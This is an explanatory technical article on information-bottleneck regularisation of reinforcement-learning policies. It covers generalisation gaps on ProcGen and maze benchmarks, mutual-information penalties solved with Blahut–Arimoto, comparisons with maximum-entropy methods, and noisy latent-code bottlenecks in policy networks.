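# Information-bottleneck regularisation of reinforcement-learning policies

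## Policies, overfitting and measures of information

Information-bottleneck regularisation is a group of methods that train reinforcement-learning agents while limiting how much information from their observations can influence their actions. Most of these methods impose the limit by subtracting a penalty from the agent's reward during training. The penalty grows with the amount of information that passes from observation to action. The main purpose is to reduce overfitting, in which an agent does well in its training environments but badly in others that differ only in detail. In theory, an agent that can use only a little of what it observes should keep the features that matter in every environment and ignore details specific to the training environments.

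### States, policies and levels

Reinforcement learning trains an agent by trial and error. At each time step, the environment is in some state s and the agent takes an action a. The environment then returns a number, the reward, and moves to a new state. In a maze, the state could be the wall layout and the agent's position, the actions could be moves in four directions, and the reward could be 1 for reaching the exit and 0 otherwise. A policy, written π(a|s), gives the probability of each action in each state; today it is usually a neural network. The return is the sum of the rewards over one episode, such as one attempt at the maze. For tasks without a fixed end, researchers multiply a reward t steps ahead by γ^t, where the discount factor γ is slightly below 1, so that the sum stays finite. Training adjusts the network to raise the expected return.

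Many agents observe only part of the state, such as the cells next to them, and the policy acts on that observation or on a history of observations. In the formulas below, S stands for whatever the policy takes as input.

For years the common benchmarks tested an agent in the very environment it had trained in, which cannot reveal overfitting. Kirk, Zhang and colleagues (2021), in *A Survey of Zero-shot Generalisation in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, set out the alternative in general form. They start from a family of environments that share their actions and differ in a context, for instance a random seed or a list of physical parameters, which stays fixed during an episode. Each context gives one level. The agent trains on some levels, and the experimenter then measures it on others without any further training. The usual summary is the generalisation gap:

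generalisation gap = average return on training levels − average return on test levels

ProcGen is a widely used suite of 16 video games with computer-generated levels. In the standard protocol, an agent trains on 200 levels of a game and is tested on the full range of levels that the generator can produce.

The gap is easy to misread. Kirk and colleagues point out that a random policy has a gap of about zero, and recommend looking first at the test return and using the gap as a supplement. A penalty so heavy that the policy ignored its observations would also close the gap without making the policy useful. Keshari (2026), in *What Does a ProcGen Generalization Gap Measure?*, therefore proposes reporting the return of uniformly random play alongside the test return and the gap. In the ProcGen game heist, Keshari's trained policies averaged 2.88 on unseen levels, compared with 3.15 for random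 play. Longer training raised the return on the training levels to 6.94 but did not change the return on unseen levels.

Test scores also depend on how actions are chosen from the policy. In miner, another of the games, Keshari's policies scored 5.93 on unseen levels when they sampled actions from their own probabilities. The same networks scored 0.60 when they always took the most probable action, which is below the 1.17 scored by random play. A policy that has to limit the information it uses tends to keep some randomness in its choices, so the method of choosing actions deserves more attention here than it usually gets.

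### Held-out levels and distribution shift

Suppose a program generates square mazes with sides of 3 to 25 cells, and an agent trains on 1,000 of them. The next maze from the same program is a held-out level. The agent has never seen it, but it comes from the same distribution as the training mazes. The program never produces a maze with sides of 40 cells, or one with sides of 15 cells and a slippery floor on which the agent sometimes slides past its turning. Testing on mazes like these is testing under distribution shift, and only this should be called "out-of-distribution" testing.

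With held-out levels, the gap should shrink as training levels are added, because a larger training set is a better sample of what the test will contain. Under distribution shift, the gap need not shrink. Kirk and colleagues note that it is easy to design families of environments in which generalising to new contexts is impossible without strong prior knowledge of those contexts. Success on held-out levels is therefore weak evidence that a policy will cope with a shift such as slippery floors.

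Overfitting can also occur without any shift. In *Quantifying Generalization in Reinforcement Learning*, Cobbe, Klimov and colleagues (2018) ran an experiment almost identical to the first half of the maze example. Their agent observed only the 9 × 9 patch of cells around it and had 500 time steps to find the goal. They varied the number of training mazes and always tested on new mazes from the same generator.

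| Training mazes | Score on training mazes | Score on held-out mazes |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 92.1 | 68.1 |
| 16,000 | 99.2 | 87.5 |
| 128,000 | 99.1 | 99.1 |

The gap closed only at around 128,000 mazes. Few tasks outside simulation offer that many training environments, so researchers look for ways to close the gap with fewer.

### How an agent memorises a maze

*How the Level Sampling Process Impacts Zero-Shot Generalisation in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Garcin, Guo and colleagues, 2023) gives a small example of an agent that memorises routes instead of learning to navigate. The agent observes only the tiles next to it and trains on three mazes. In each maze, a trail of pale green tiles leads to the goal, and following it would be a good general rule. But the first maze also has a shortcut, so the agent can do better on the training set by identifying each maze from its first observation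 and taking the route it has memorised for that maze. When it is placed in a fourth maze whose starting position looks the same as the first maze's, it takes the route memorised for the first maze and fails, although it could have followed the green trail.

A learning algorithm that produces a policy which memorises its training levels has found the better solution to the problem it was set. Bertran, Phielipp and colleagues (2020), in *Instance-based Generalization in Reinforcement Learning*, proved that on a finite set of levels a policy that uses the identity of the level can do at least as well as any policy that uses only the true state of the game, and may do better. On the full distribution of levels the order reverses. They compare the memorising policy to a speed-runner, a player who knows a level by heart and jumps without looking because no hazard waits at the landing. A background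 theme can identify a level, but so can details the agent has good reason to notice, such as two enemies before the first platform if only one training level has them.

Their experiment used CoinRun, a platform game that gives a reward of 10 for reaching a coin at the end of the level. An agent trained on 500 levels averaged 9.74 on those levels and 7.47 on new ones. An agent trained on an unlimited number of levels averaged 9.14 in training and 9.05 on new levels. Choosing between the two by training return alone would therefore have favoured the agent that generalised worse.

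A policy can also overfit without memorising routes. Ghosh, Rahme and colleagues (2021), in *Why Generalization in RL is Difficult*, imagine a robot zookeeper that has to find the otters. It can peek through the windows of the enclosures, which works 95% of the time in every zoo, or it can read a hand-drawn map. In the training zoos the robot learns to read every map correctly, so map-reading earns a higher return and the robot learns to prefer it. In new zoos it misreads some of the maps, and if it reads fewer than 95% of them correctly, it would have done better to peek. The training reward does not reflect this risk. An information penalty might discourage map-reading, provided that map-reading uses more information from the observation than peeking does.

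### Entropy, KL divergence and mutual information

Penalising information requires a way to measure it. Suppose an agent has two actions, turning left and turning right, and two states, which are kinds of junction it meets equally often. In the first state, it observes a green tile on the left and always turns left. In the second, it observes no tile and turns left or right with equal probability.

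Entropy measures uncertainty about a single variable:

H(A) = −Σ p(a) log p(a)

Entropy is measured in bits with base-2 logarithms and in nats with natural logarithms. One nat is about 1.44 bits. The agent's action has an entropy of 0 bits at a green-tile junction and 1 bit at a blank one. An observer who did not know the kind of junction would see left turns 75% of the time, which gives H(A) = 0.811 bits. Entropy does not measure whether the differences between actions matter. ProcGen offers 15 actions in every game, but by Keshari's count only 4 to 11 of them have distinct effects, and between 32% and 66% of the trained policies' entropy came from choices among actions with the same effect.

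KL divergence compares two distributions over the same outcomes:

D(p‖q) = Σ p(a) log [p(a)/q(a)]

The divergence is never negative, and *Reinforcement Learning, Bit by Bit* (2021) gives the standard result that it is zero only when the two distributions are equal. Its value depends on the order of the distributions. The divergence of "always left" from a fair coin is 1 bit, while the divergence of a fair coin from "always left" is infinite, because the coin sometimes produces a right turn, which has probability zero under "always left".

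Mutual information measures how much two variables have to do with each other. *Lecture Notes on Algorithmic Information Theory* (2025) defines it as the reduction in uncertainty about one variable that comes from knowing the other. For states and actions this is

I(S;A) = H(A) − H(A|S)

where H(A|S) is the entropy that remains, on average, once the state is known. An equivalent form is the average, over states, of the KL divergence between the policy in that state and the overall distribution of actions. The two-junction policy shows that the forms agree:

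| | P(left) | P(right) | Entropy of the action (bits) | KL divergence from the overall distribution (bits) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Green tile on the left | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0.415 |
| No tile in view | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1 | 0.208 |
| Mean over both | 0.75 | 0.25 | 0.5 | 0.311 |

The first formula gives I(S;A) = 0.811 − 0.5 = 0.311 bits, which is the mean in the last column. The policy uses more information at the green-tile junction, where it departs further from its average behaviour. Measuring the divergences from a fair coin instead of the true overall distribution raises the mean to 0.5 bits. Methods that train neural networks use overestimates of this kind as a workable upper bound. I(S;A) is also called policy complexity, and it is zero for any policy that has the same action probabilities in every state, whether its actions are random or fixed.

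One theorem does much of the work in later arguments. Suppose that Z depends on X only through Y, so that the three form a chain X → Y → Z. The data-processing inequality then states that

I(X;Z) ≤ I(X;Y)

Processing Y, whether deterministically or randomly, cannot add information about X. Many of the methods split the policy into an encoder, which turns the state S into a code Z, and a second part that chooses the action A from Z alone. This gives the chain S → Z → A, so I(S;A) can be no larger than I(S;Z), and any upper bound on I(S;Z) also applies to I(S;A). A bound on I(S;A) does not limit I(S;Z) in the same way, because the code may contain a great deal of information about the state that never affects the actions.

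The inequality also applies to the identity of the training level. The level influences the code only through the observation, so the code cannot carry more information about the level than about the observation. Identifying one of 200 equally likely levels takes log₂ 200, or about 7.6 bits, so a code limited to 3 bits cannot do it reliably in one step. An agent with memory could still collect the 7.6 bits over several steps. For the three training mazes of Garcin and colleagues, 1.6 bits would be enough, which is hardly more than an agent needs to choose between two or three directions.

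### The original information bottleneck

*The information bottleneck method* (Tishby, Pereira and Bialek, 1999) is about what makes a good summary of a signal, rather than about agents. Compression alone is not a sufficient criterion, because one can always compress further by discarding more detail. The established theory of lossy compression requires the user to supply a distortion function, which states how bad each error is. Tishby, Pereira and Bialek objected that choosing this function already amounts to choosing which features matter. They instead defined the relevant information in a signal X as the information it provides about a second variable, Y. If X is a recording of speech and Y is the transcript, the relevant information is whatever the recording tells us about the words, and the speaker's accent and the hum of the room are irrelevant. If Y is the speaker's identity, the accent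 matters a good deal.

Given the joint distribution of X and Y, the method looks for a random encoding p(z|x) that minimises

I(X;Z) − β′ I(Z;Y)

The first term measures the information the code carries about X, and the second measures the relevant information it keeps. (The prime distinguishes their multiplier from the β used in the rest of this subject.) Because the encoder has access to X but not to Y, the variables form a chain Y → X → Z. The data-processing inequality then gives I(Z;Y) ≤ I(X;Y), which means that a code can lose relevant information but cannot create it. *To Compress or Not to Compress* (2023), a review of information theory in self-supervised learning, makes the same argument for the codes inside neural networks. At β′ = 0 the best encoding sends every signal to a single code and keeps nothing, and as β′ grows the encoding becomes more detailed. Tishby and colleagues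 stress that no single level of detail is the right one.

They also derived the form of the best encoding:

p(z|x) ∝ p(z) exp(−β′ D(p(y|x)‖p(y|z)))

A signal x is likely to receive the code z when x and z lead to nearly the same prediction of Y. Two recordings of the same sentence get the same code, which discards the differences between them. The agent in the maze should likewise give the same code to two observations that call for the same turn, even if the surrounding details would reveal which training maze it is in.

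### What changes in reinforcement learning

In the maze, however, nobody supplies Y. There is no list of correct turns to be informative about, only a reward that may arrive hundreds of steps later. Expected return therefore takes the place of I(Z;Y), and the general objective becomes

maximise: expected return − β × information the policy uses about the state

where the second term may be I(S;A), I(S;Z) or something related. Return is not simply another measure of relevance. It weighs each distinction by its consequences. Telling apart two corridors that reach the exit equally fast earns nothing, while telling a pit from a shadow can decide the whole episode, and either distinction may take one bit.

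The other change concerns the data. Tishby and colleagues treat the distribution of X as fixed and known. In reinforcement learning the policy's own actions determine which states come up. Ghosh and colleagues write the resulting state distribution as

d^π(s) = (1 − γ) E[Σ γ^t 1(s_t = s)]

which is the share of its time, discounted by γ, that an agent following π spends in state s. Mutual information depends on this distribution as well as on the policy. Suppose the agent's route changes so that nine junctions in ten have a green tile. Its rule for turning is the same as before, but I(S;A) falls from 0.311 to 0.186 bits. An agent under an information penalty can thus save in two ways, by responding less to what it observes or by keeping to places where there is less to respond to. It also follows that an information cost measured on the training levels need not hold on the test levels, where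 the same policy may spend its time in other states.

The original information bottleneck puts its multiplier, β′, on I(Z;Y), whereas the penalty weight β used here multiplies I(X;Z). Minimising I(X;Z) − β′ I(Z;Y) is equivalent to maximising I(Z;Y) − (1/β′) I(X;Z), so β corresponds to 1/β′, and compression gets stronger as β rises or β′ falls. In reinforcement learning, β is the reward given up per nat of information, so its value is hard to interpret without knowing the scale of the rewards. If a designer multiplies every reward by ten, β must also rise tenfold to leave the best policy unchanged. At β = 0.1, the two-junction policy, which uses 0.311 bits (0.216 nats) per decision, gives up about 0.02 of reward at each junction, compared with a reward of 1 for reaching the exit.

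## Charging a policy for the information its actions carry about the state

The most direct information penalty charges the agent for its policy complexity, I(S;A). If each episode contains a single decision, the objective is

maximise: E[r(s,a)] − β I(S;A)

where the environment draws the state s from a fixed distribution p(s) and pays the reward r(s,a). This is the classical problem of lossy compression in another setting: the state is the signal, the action is its compressed description, and the lost reward is the distortion. Economists study the same problem under the name of rational inattention, as a model of people who cannot attend to everything, and Leibfried and Grau-Moya (2019), in *Mutual-Information Regularization in Markov Decision Processes and Actor-Critic Learning*, list further uses in neuroscience and machine learning.

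In some applications, the limit on information is a real limit on communication. Pase, Gündüz and Zorzi (2022), in *Rate-Constrained Remote Contextual Bandits*, give the example of a content owner who observes a website's visitors and must tell a remote controller which advertisement to show each of them, over a link that carries a limited number of bits per visitor. Naming any one of K advertisements takes log₂ K bits, but a policy that shows most visitors the same advertisement can use fewer bits per visitor on average. Pase and colleagues let the number of simultaneous decisions grow without limit and identified two ranges of link capacity. The reward lost relative to the best choices grows in proportion to the number of rounds in the lower range, but more slowly in the higher range, where the average loss per round can therefore shrink towards zero.

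### The cost of departing from average behaviour

The policy's marginal action distribution, p(a) = Σ p(s) π(a|s), is its overall distribution of actions. Writing out both entropies in I(S;A) gives

I(S;A) = −Σ p(a) log p(a) + Σ p(s) π(a|s) log π(a|s)

Because p(a) is itself an average over states, the first sum equals −Σ p(s) π(a|s) log p(a). The two logarithms then combine into the average KL divergence already computed for the two-junction policy:

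I(S;A) = Σ p(s) D(π(·|s)‖p)

The agent therefore pays, in each state, for the distance between what it does there and what it does on average.

A training algorithm seldom knows p(a) exactly and has to use some other distribution q(a) in its place. Splitting log(π/q) into log(π/p) + log(p/q) shows what this costs:

Σ p(s) D(π(·|s)‖q) = I(S;A) + D(p‖q)

The last term is zero only when q = p, so any other comparison distribution makes the penalty too large. An algorithm can therefore maximise reward minus penalty over the policy and q together and still solve the original problem.

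### The best policy for a single decision

With q held fixed, the problem separates into one small problem per state. In state s the agent maximises

Σ π(a|s) [r(s,a) − β log(π(a|s)/q(a))]

subject to the probabilities summing to 1. Adding a Lagrange multiplier λ for that constraint and setting the derivative for each action to zero gives

r(s,a) − β log(π(a|s)/q(a)) − β − λ = 0

Since λ is the same for every action in the state, it only affects the normalisation. Solving for π, and putting q = p, gives the optimum:

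π(a|s) = p(a) exp(r(s,a)/β) / Z(s), with Z(s) = Σ p(a) exp(r(s,a)/β)

The policy starts from a default distribution over actions, p(a), and shifts probability towards actions with higher value in the current state. If one action's value is β higher than another's, the shift multiplies the odds of choosing it over the other by e, or about 2.7. A large β keeps the policy close to p(a), while a small β makes the best action nearly certain.

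This is not yet a solution, because p(a) on the right-hand side depends on the policy on the left. The standard remedy is the Blahut–Arimoto algorithm, which information theorists developed for computing the limits of compression and communication. It alternates between two steps:

1. Compute the marginal p(a) from the current policy.
2. Compute a new policy from that marginal with the formula above.

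Each step maximises the same objective over one of its two arguments, so the objective never falls. Leibfried and Grau-Moya proved that the alternation converges to an optimum at a rate of 1/M after M rounds, provided that rewards are bounded and the initial policy gives every action a nonzero probability. For a uniform initial policy, their upper bound on the average shortfall over the M rounds is β ln|A|/M, where |A| is the number of actions. The initial probabilities must be nonzero because the formula multiplies each action's habit by the tilt, so an action with zero probability stays at zero.

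### Two states, one of them rare

Suppose a common state occurs with probability 0.9 and a rare state with probability 0.1. Each state has its own matching action, which earns 1, while the other action earns 0. An agent that ignores the state and always takes the common state's action earns 0.9 on average. An agent that always matches the state earns 1, but its actions reveal the state completely, so they carry 0.469 bits of information about it, the entropy of a 0.9/0.1 split.

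At β = 0.25, starting from equal probabilities, the Blahut–Arimoto algorithm moves the marginal probability of the common action from 0.5 to 0.886, 0.910, 0.914 and finally about 0.915. The resulting policy earns 0.982 and uses 0.34 bits. Other penalty weights give the following optima:

| β | P(match) in the common state | P(match) in the rare state | Expected reward | I(S;A) in bits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
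| 0.1 | 1.000 | 1.000 | 1.000 | 0.468 |
| 0.25 | 0.998 | 0.835 | 0.982 | 0.339 |
| 0.4 | 0.998 | 0.263 | 0.924 | 0.082 |
| 0.455 or more | 1 | 0 | 0.900 | 0 |

As the penalty rises, the policy gives up almost nothing in the common state and nearly everything in the rare one, because acting in the rare state takes far more information per visit. At β = 0.25, the policy uses 0.12 bits per visit in the common state, where the right action is close to the agent's habit, and 2.35 bits per visit in the rare state. The rare state makes up a tenth of the visits but accounts for more than two thirds of the total information.

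The exact point at which the policy stops looking at the state comes from following one round of the algorithm. A round multiplies the marginal probability of any action by

Σ p(s) exp(r(s,a)/β) / Z(s)

Suppose the agent almost always takes the common action, so that Z is e^(1/β) in the common state and 1 in the rare state. With w = e^(1/β), the multiplier for the rare action is 0.9/w + 0.1w. If the multiplier exceeds 1, a small probability of taking the rare action grows from round to round, and if it is below 1, that probability shrinks to zero. The multiplier equals 1 at w = 9, which gives β = 1/ln 9, or about 0.455. At this value of β and above, the best policy ignores the state.

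The threshold depends on how often the rare state occurs and on the reward for matching in it. Reducing the state's probability from 0.1 to 0.01 lowers the threshold to 0.218. Halving the reward while keeping the probability at 0.1 lowers the threshold by almost exactly the same amount, and raising the reward to 5 lifts it to about 5.4. Under an information penalty, a policy therefore first drops distinctions that are rare or worth little, but it keeps a rare distinction when enough reward depends on it.

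This can help or hurt generalisation. Details that identify a single training level are rare by construction, and many are worth little, so a penalty of this kind tends to make the policy ignore them. But the penalty depends on how often states occur in training, so the policy can also neglect a state that matters later. If the two states become equally common after training, the policy trained at β = 0.25 drops from 0.982 to 0.917, and a policy trained above the threshold drops from 0.9 to 0.5.

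A penalty on I(S;A) also cannot distinguish between policies that take the same actions for different reasons, because I(S;A) depends only on which actions the policy takes in which states. In the mazes of Garcin and colleagues, an agent that follows the green trail and an agent that recalls a memorised route may take the same turns wherever there is no shortcut. Both then receive the same penalty, although only the trail-follower has learned something that carries over to new mazes. Penalties on a latent code inside the network are appealing partly because they apply to the features themselves.

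Always taking the most probable action after training can undo the compression. For β below about 0.35, matching is the more probable action in both states, so the agent matches every time and uses the full 0.469 bits. Between 0.35 and the threshold, the same rule makes the agent ignore the state, so it uses no information about it.

### Maximum-entropy methods charge for something else

A better-known family of algorithms, maximum-entropy reinforcement learning, adds a bonus for randomness to the reward. The bonus is β times the entropy of the policy in each state. As Galashov, Jayakumar and colleagues (2019), in *Information Asymmetry in KL-Regularized RL*, point out, this is the same, up to a constant, as penalising the KL divergence from a uniform distribution over actions. It is tempting to conclude that the two families are nearly the same. They differ in whether the comparison distribution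 can move, and putting a uniform q into the earlier identity shows the consequence:

Σ p(s) D(π(·|s)‖uniform) = I(S;A) + [log|A| − H(A)]

Maximum-entropy reinforcement learning penalises an agent both for the information its actions carry about the state and for favouring some actions overall. For the agent at the green-tile and blank junctions, the total penalty of 0.5 bits consists of 0.311 bits of information about the state and 0.189 bits for turning left more often than right. An agent that always turns left uses no information about the state but incurs a penalty of 1 bit per decision, while an agent that flips a coin incurs none, because the entropy bonus rewards randomness even when actions ignore the state.

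In the example with the common and the rare state, the maximum-entropy policy matches with the same probability, w/(1 + w), in both states:

| β | Penalty | Expected reward | I(S;A) in bits |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | Mutual information | 0.982 | 0.339 |
| 0.25 | Maximum entropy | 0.982 | 0.383 |
| 0.5 | Mutual information | 0.900 | 0 |
| 0.5 | Maximum entropy | 0.881 | 0.185 |

At β = 0.25 the two policies make errors equally often, but the policy under the mutual-information penalty makes most of its errors in the rare state, where acting correctly takes more information. It therefore needs less information for the same reward. At β = 0.5 the maximum-entropy policy still responds to the state but earns less reward than the best policy that ignores it. As β grows further, the maximum-entropy policy approaches random choice, with a reward of 0.5, while the other policy's reward stays at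 0.9. Leibfried and Grau-Moya found the same pattern in a grid world. Under heavy regularisation, the values computed with a uniform comparison distribution approached those of random behaviour, while the values computed with an optimised one approached those of the best policy that ignores the state.

One advantage of the uniform distribution is that the maximum-entropy policy's expected reward does not change with the frequencies of the two states, because the policy is equally accurate in both. If the rare state becomes as common as the other, the maximum-entropy policy still earns 0.982 at β = 0.25, compared with 0.917 for the policy under the mutual-information penalty. Compression that exploits the training frequencies is more efficient, but it depends on those frequencies staying the same.

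*Soft Q-Learning with Mutual-Information Regularization* (Grau-Moya, Leibfried and Vrancx, 2019) gives a different argument against the uniform distribution. Entropy bonuses help a policy explore by encouraging it to put some probability on every action, but that is undesirable when some actions matter much more than others. For example, an agent that needs only 4 of its 15 actions gains little from being pulled back towards the other 11.

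### From one decision to many

In a task with many steps, the agent pays the penalty at each of them:

maximise: E[Σ γ^t (r(s_t,a_t) − β log(π(a_t|s_t)/p(a_t)))]

The one-step solution carries over almost unchanged. Let Q(s,a) stand for the immediate reward plus the discounted value of the state that follows, counting future penalties as well as future rewards. For a given marginal p(a), the best policy and the value of each state are

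π(a|s) ∝ p(a) exp(Q(s,a)/β)

V(s) = β log Σ p(a) exp(Q(s,a)/β)

Ordinary planning algorithms compute values by repeatedly applying a Bellman recursion like this one until they converge. This recursion also contains p(a), which needs its own update.

In 2011, Tishby and Polani, in *Information Theory of Decisions and Actions*, set out an early version of this combination. Their charge covers more than the agent's decisions. They defined the "information-to-go" as the KL divergence between the whole future sequence of states and actions and a prior in which every step is independent of the others. For each transition, it adds two terms:

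log [p(s′|s,a)/p̂(s′)] + log [π(a′|s′)/p(a′)]

where p̂ is a fixed prior over states. The first term measures how strongly the environment responded to the action. The second, averaged over states, is the agent's own decision cost. Minimising the sum of both while maintaining a given level of reward leads to equations that combine Bellman's recursion with the Blahut–Arimoto steps.

Tishby and Polani tried the method in a small maze with a penalty of 1 for every step until the agent reached the opposite corner. When the penalty on information was large, the agent wandered almost at random and took many steps to reach the goal. As that penalty shrank, its route grew shorter and its choices less random. In the limit of no information penalty, the method still picked a policy that needed the least information among those with equally short routes, which ordinary planning does not do. At every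 setting they tried, the iterations settled on one policy, but Tishby and Polani left a proof of convergence to later work.

A later talk, *Future Information Minimization as PAC Bayes regularization in Reinforcement Learning*, focused only on control information, the information involved in selecting actions. It presented INFO-RL, an algorithm that trades this information against reward. It also used a PAC-Bayes bound, a kind of statistical guarantee, to argue that the resulting random policies are robust to uncertainty about the rewards, which is a narrower property than coping with unseen levels.

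### When the agent affects which states it meets

In the two-state example, the environment chose the state. Once the policy influences p(s), any change to the policy also shifts the marginal p(a), and with it the penalty in every state. Leibfried and Grau-Moya explain that a standard planner can update each state separately, but here the penalty in one state depends on the policy in all the others, so the usual proofs that the values converge to a unique solution do not apply directly. Their own convergence theorem covers a single application of the recursion, with the value estimates and the state distribution held fixed. They had evidence from grid worlds that the repeated process converges, but no general proof.

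One way around the difficulty is to fix the state distribution in advance. Tishby and Polani used a uniform distribution over states, which keeps the mathematics tractable but changes what the penalty does. If the common and rare states are treated as equally frequent, the best marginal is an even split between the two actions, and the solution is the same as the maximum-entropy one. The policy then no longer tends to drop rare distinctions first, because no state counts as rare. A fixed distribution over all conceivable states makes even less sense for a simulated robot, since its body can never reach most combinations of joint positions and speeds. Leibfried and Grau-Moya therefore estimated the marginal from states the agent had visited.

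The agent may even give up reward to avoid states that call for a response. Suppose that a short route to the exit earns a total reward of 1 but passes four junctions, where the correct turn is left or right with equal probability. A longer route goes straight ahead in every maze and earns 0.9. Taking all four turns correctly requires 4 ln 2, or about 2.77, nats of information, while going straight ahead requires none. Once β exceeds about 0.036, the penalty for this information outweighs the extra 0.1 of reward, and the long route is better than four perfect turns. The agent then reduces its penalty by avoiding junctions rather than by using less information at each one. van Dijk and Polani (2011), in *Look-Ahead Relevant Information*, studied how an agent's current choices can reduce the sensory information it has to process later without requiring it to give up performance.

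Such detours could help generalisation if every new maze has the straight corridor. They could also hurt it, because an agent that avoided all junctions in training has never learned what to do at one.

### Learning the marginal with neural networks

Grau-Moya and colleagues brought the penalty to deep reinforcement learning by modifying soft Q-learning, a maximum-entropy method that estimates Q(s,a) with a neural network and draws actions in proportion to exp(Q/β). Soft Q-learning compares the policy with a uniform distribution over actions. They instead compared it with the marginal action distribution, learned alongside the action values, which turned the entropy bonus into a mutual-information penalty. Leibfried and Grau-Moya report that this change significantly improved performance in Atari games, which have a small set of discrete actions.

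A robot's motor commands are continuous, so an algorithm cannot count how often each one occurs. Leibfried and Grau-Moya designed MIRACLE for this case. It is an actor-critic method, in which one network selects actions and others estimate their value. A further network learns the marginal. It takes random noise as input, with no information about the state, and learns to produce actions like those in the replay buffer, which stores the agent's past experience. The penalty on an action is the log of the ratio of its probability under the policy to its probability under the learned marginal.

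Leibfried and Grau-Moya compared MIRACLE with soft actor-critic, the leading maximum-entropy method for such tasks at the time, using implementations that differed only in the comparison distribution. Over ten random seeds per task in the MuJoCo physics simulator, MIRACLE scored consistently higher on the lower-dimensional robots. Results on the more complex robots were mixed, with a clear gain for the four-legged Ant. They suggest that some tasks showed no gain because the learned marginal reflects past actions, so the penalty favours what the agent used to do, which may differ from what it should do next.

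These experiments isolate the effect of the comparison distribution well, but they provide little evidence about overfitting because the agents were scored in the environments in which they trained. A learned marginal can raise the training return by reducing the penalty on a useful habit, even if the policy generalises no better.

### Reaction times and simpler descriptions of a task

Cognitive scientists use the same objective to describe how people act when attention and memory are limited, and call this policy compression. *Policy Complexity, Reaction Time, and Bounded Rationality in Reinforcement Learning* (Wu and Sims, 2026) extends it to sequential tasks. Its algorithm, MI-SARSA, estimates the marginal p(a) with a running average of recent actions and subtracts β log(π(a|s)/p(a)) from each reward. It then learns action values as usual, from the adjusted reward and the estimated value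 of the next step.

They also predict that the reaction time in a state equals a fixed motor delay plus an amount proportional to D(π(·|s)‖p), because the agent needs longer to depart further from its habits. This generalises a finding from the 1950s by the psychologist W. E. Hick, whose subjects' response times rose roughly in proportion to the information needed to choose a response. In the two-state example at β = 0.25, the information part of the delay would be about twenty times as long in the rare state as in the common one. In two small grid worlds, Wu and Sims found that stronger penalties made the predicted reactions faster nearly everywhere, but reactions stayed slow beside holes in the ice and along the edge of a cliff, where a mistake can lose a lot of reward. They set the formula's constants arbitrarily and did not fit the model to human data, so its account of human timing remains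 a hypothesis.

Wu and Sims also trained the agent on 20 related maps in sequence, for 100 episodes each. With a weak penalty, its return fell sharply at every change of map. With a strong penalty the fall was smaller, but the return at the end of each map declined steadily as β rose. Part of this apparent robustness is an artefact of measuring the fall in return, because an agent with a lower return before the change has less return to lose. At the highest values of β the return even rose after a change of map, which Wu and Sims attribute to an agent that was still learning slowly when the previous map ended. Because the agent kept training after each change, the experiment measures adaptation rather than performance on unseen maps without further training.

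*Adaptive state-action abstractions via rate-distortion* (Rosas, 2026) compresses the description of the task instead of the finished policy. An encoder replaces states and actions with a smaller set of abstract ones, and the objective separately penalises the information retained about states and about actions. Two state–action pairs count as similar if they earn similar rewards and lead to similar next states. A version of the Blahut–Arimoto algorithm then finds the encoder for each level of compression.

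Planning begins with a coarse description. Rosas proved that the error in the estimated values is at most 1/(1 − γ) times the sum of two terms, one for how far the planner is from solving the coarse problem and one for the detail the coarse description leaves out. The planner switches to a finer description once the first term has fallen to the size of the second, because more work on the coarse problem would then do little to reduce the error.

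Rosas measured how much of each task remained at the first point where the policy performed optimally, expressed as the effective number of state–action pairs divided by the original number. The effective number is 2 raised to the number of bits retained. For comparison, "exact merging" combines only pairs that are perfectly equivalent for planning.

| Task | Original pairs | Kept by exact merging | Kept by the adaptive method | Share of states kept | Share of actions kept |
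|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Four Rooms | 1,664 | 95.2% | 31.8% | 36.8% | 86.4% |
| Taxi | 3,006 | 33.3% | 15.9% | 66.5% | 23.9% |
| DoorKey | 1,165 | 20.1% | 13.3% | 37.3% | 35.7% |

In Four Rooms, a navigation task, most of the reduction comes from states, because many positions call for similar behaviour. In Taxi it comes from actions, because picking up and dropping off a passenger matter only in a few places. A single number such as I(S;A) would not show this difference. The adaptive method can discard more than exact merging because a good policy needs only the ranking of the actions that matter to be right, not every value. All three tasks are small enough to list every state in a table, and Rosas evaluated each policy on the same task the method had used to build the abstraction.

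## Putting a noisy bottleneck inside the policy network

A penalty on I(S;A) limits information at the policy's output. A network can also limit information at a layer between the observation and the choice of action. The usual way to do this is to add noise to that layer and penalise the network for making the layer's signal stand out from the noise. Alemi, Fischer and colleagues developed this technique for image classifiers in *Deep Variational Information Bottleneck* (2016). The Blahut–Arimoto algorithm is infeasible for deep networks, so they replaced the exact information with an upper bound that gradient descent can lower.

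### From state to action through a noisy code

In a policy of this kind, each decision takes four steps:

1. An encoder network reads the state s and outputs a mean μ(s) and a standard deviation σ(s) for every dimension of the code.
2. The agent draws random noise ε from a standard normal distribution and forms the code z = μ(s) + σ(s)ε.
3. A decoder network reads z, without seeing s, and outputs the action probabilities π(a|z), from which the agent samples its action.
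4. The training algorithm computes the KL divergence between the encoder's distribution p(z|s) and a prior over codes q(z), and multiplies it by β to get the penalty. The prior is the same for every state and is usually a standard normal distribution.

The formula in the second step is called the reparameterisation trick. Because the noise comes from outside the network, z is a smooth function of μ and σ, so the training algorithm can compute how a small change in either would have changed the result.

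### What the penalty bounds

The information in the code is the average divergence of p(z|s) from p(z), the distribution of codes over all states:

I(Z;S) = E[D(p(z|s)‖p(z))]

Computing p(z) would require running the encoder on every state, so the penalty uses q(z) in its place. The effect is the same as when an algorithm replaces the marginal action distribution with some other distribution. Splitting log(p(z|s)/q(z)) into log(p(z|s)/p(z)) + log(p(z)/q(z)) and averaging gives

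E[D(p(z|s)‖q(z))] = I(Z;S) + D(p(z)‖q(z))

Premkumar and Lucioni (2026), in *The Diffusion Encoder*, state this identity for encoders in general. The last term cannot be negative, so the penalty is never smaller than the information, and the slack is exactly the divergence between the average distribution of codes and the prior. Adding the data-processing inequality gives a bound on the actions too:

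I(S;A) ≤ I(S;Z) ≤ E[D(p(z|s)‖q(z))]

With a Gaussian encoder and a standard normal prior, the divergence in one state has a simple formula:

D(p(z|s)‖q(z)) = ½ Σ (μ² + σ² − ln σ² − 1)

where the sum runs over the dimensions of the code. A dimension with mean 1 and standard deviation 0.5 costs ½(1 + 0.25 + 1.386 − 1), or 0.82 nats. Of this, 0.5 nats come from moving the mean away from zero and 0.32 from reducing the noise. Precision is expensive: at mean 0, a standard deviation of 0.1 costs 1.81 nats and one of 0.01 costs 4.11. A code with no noise at all would cost infinitely much.

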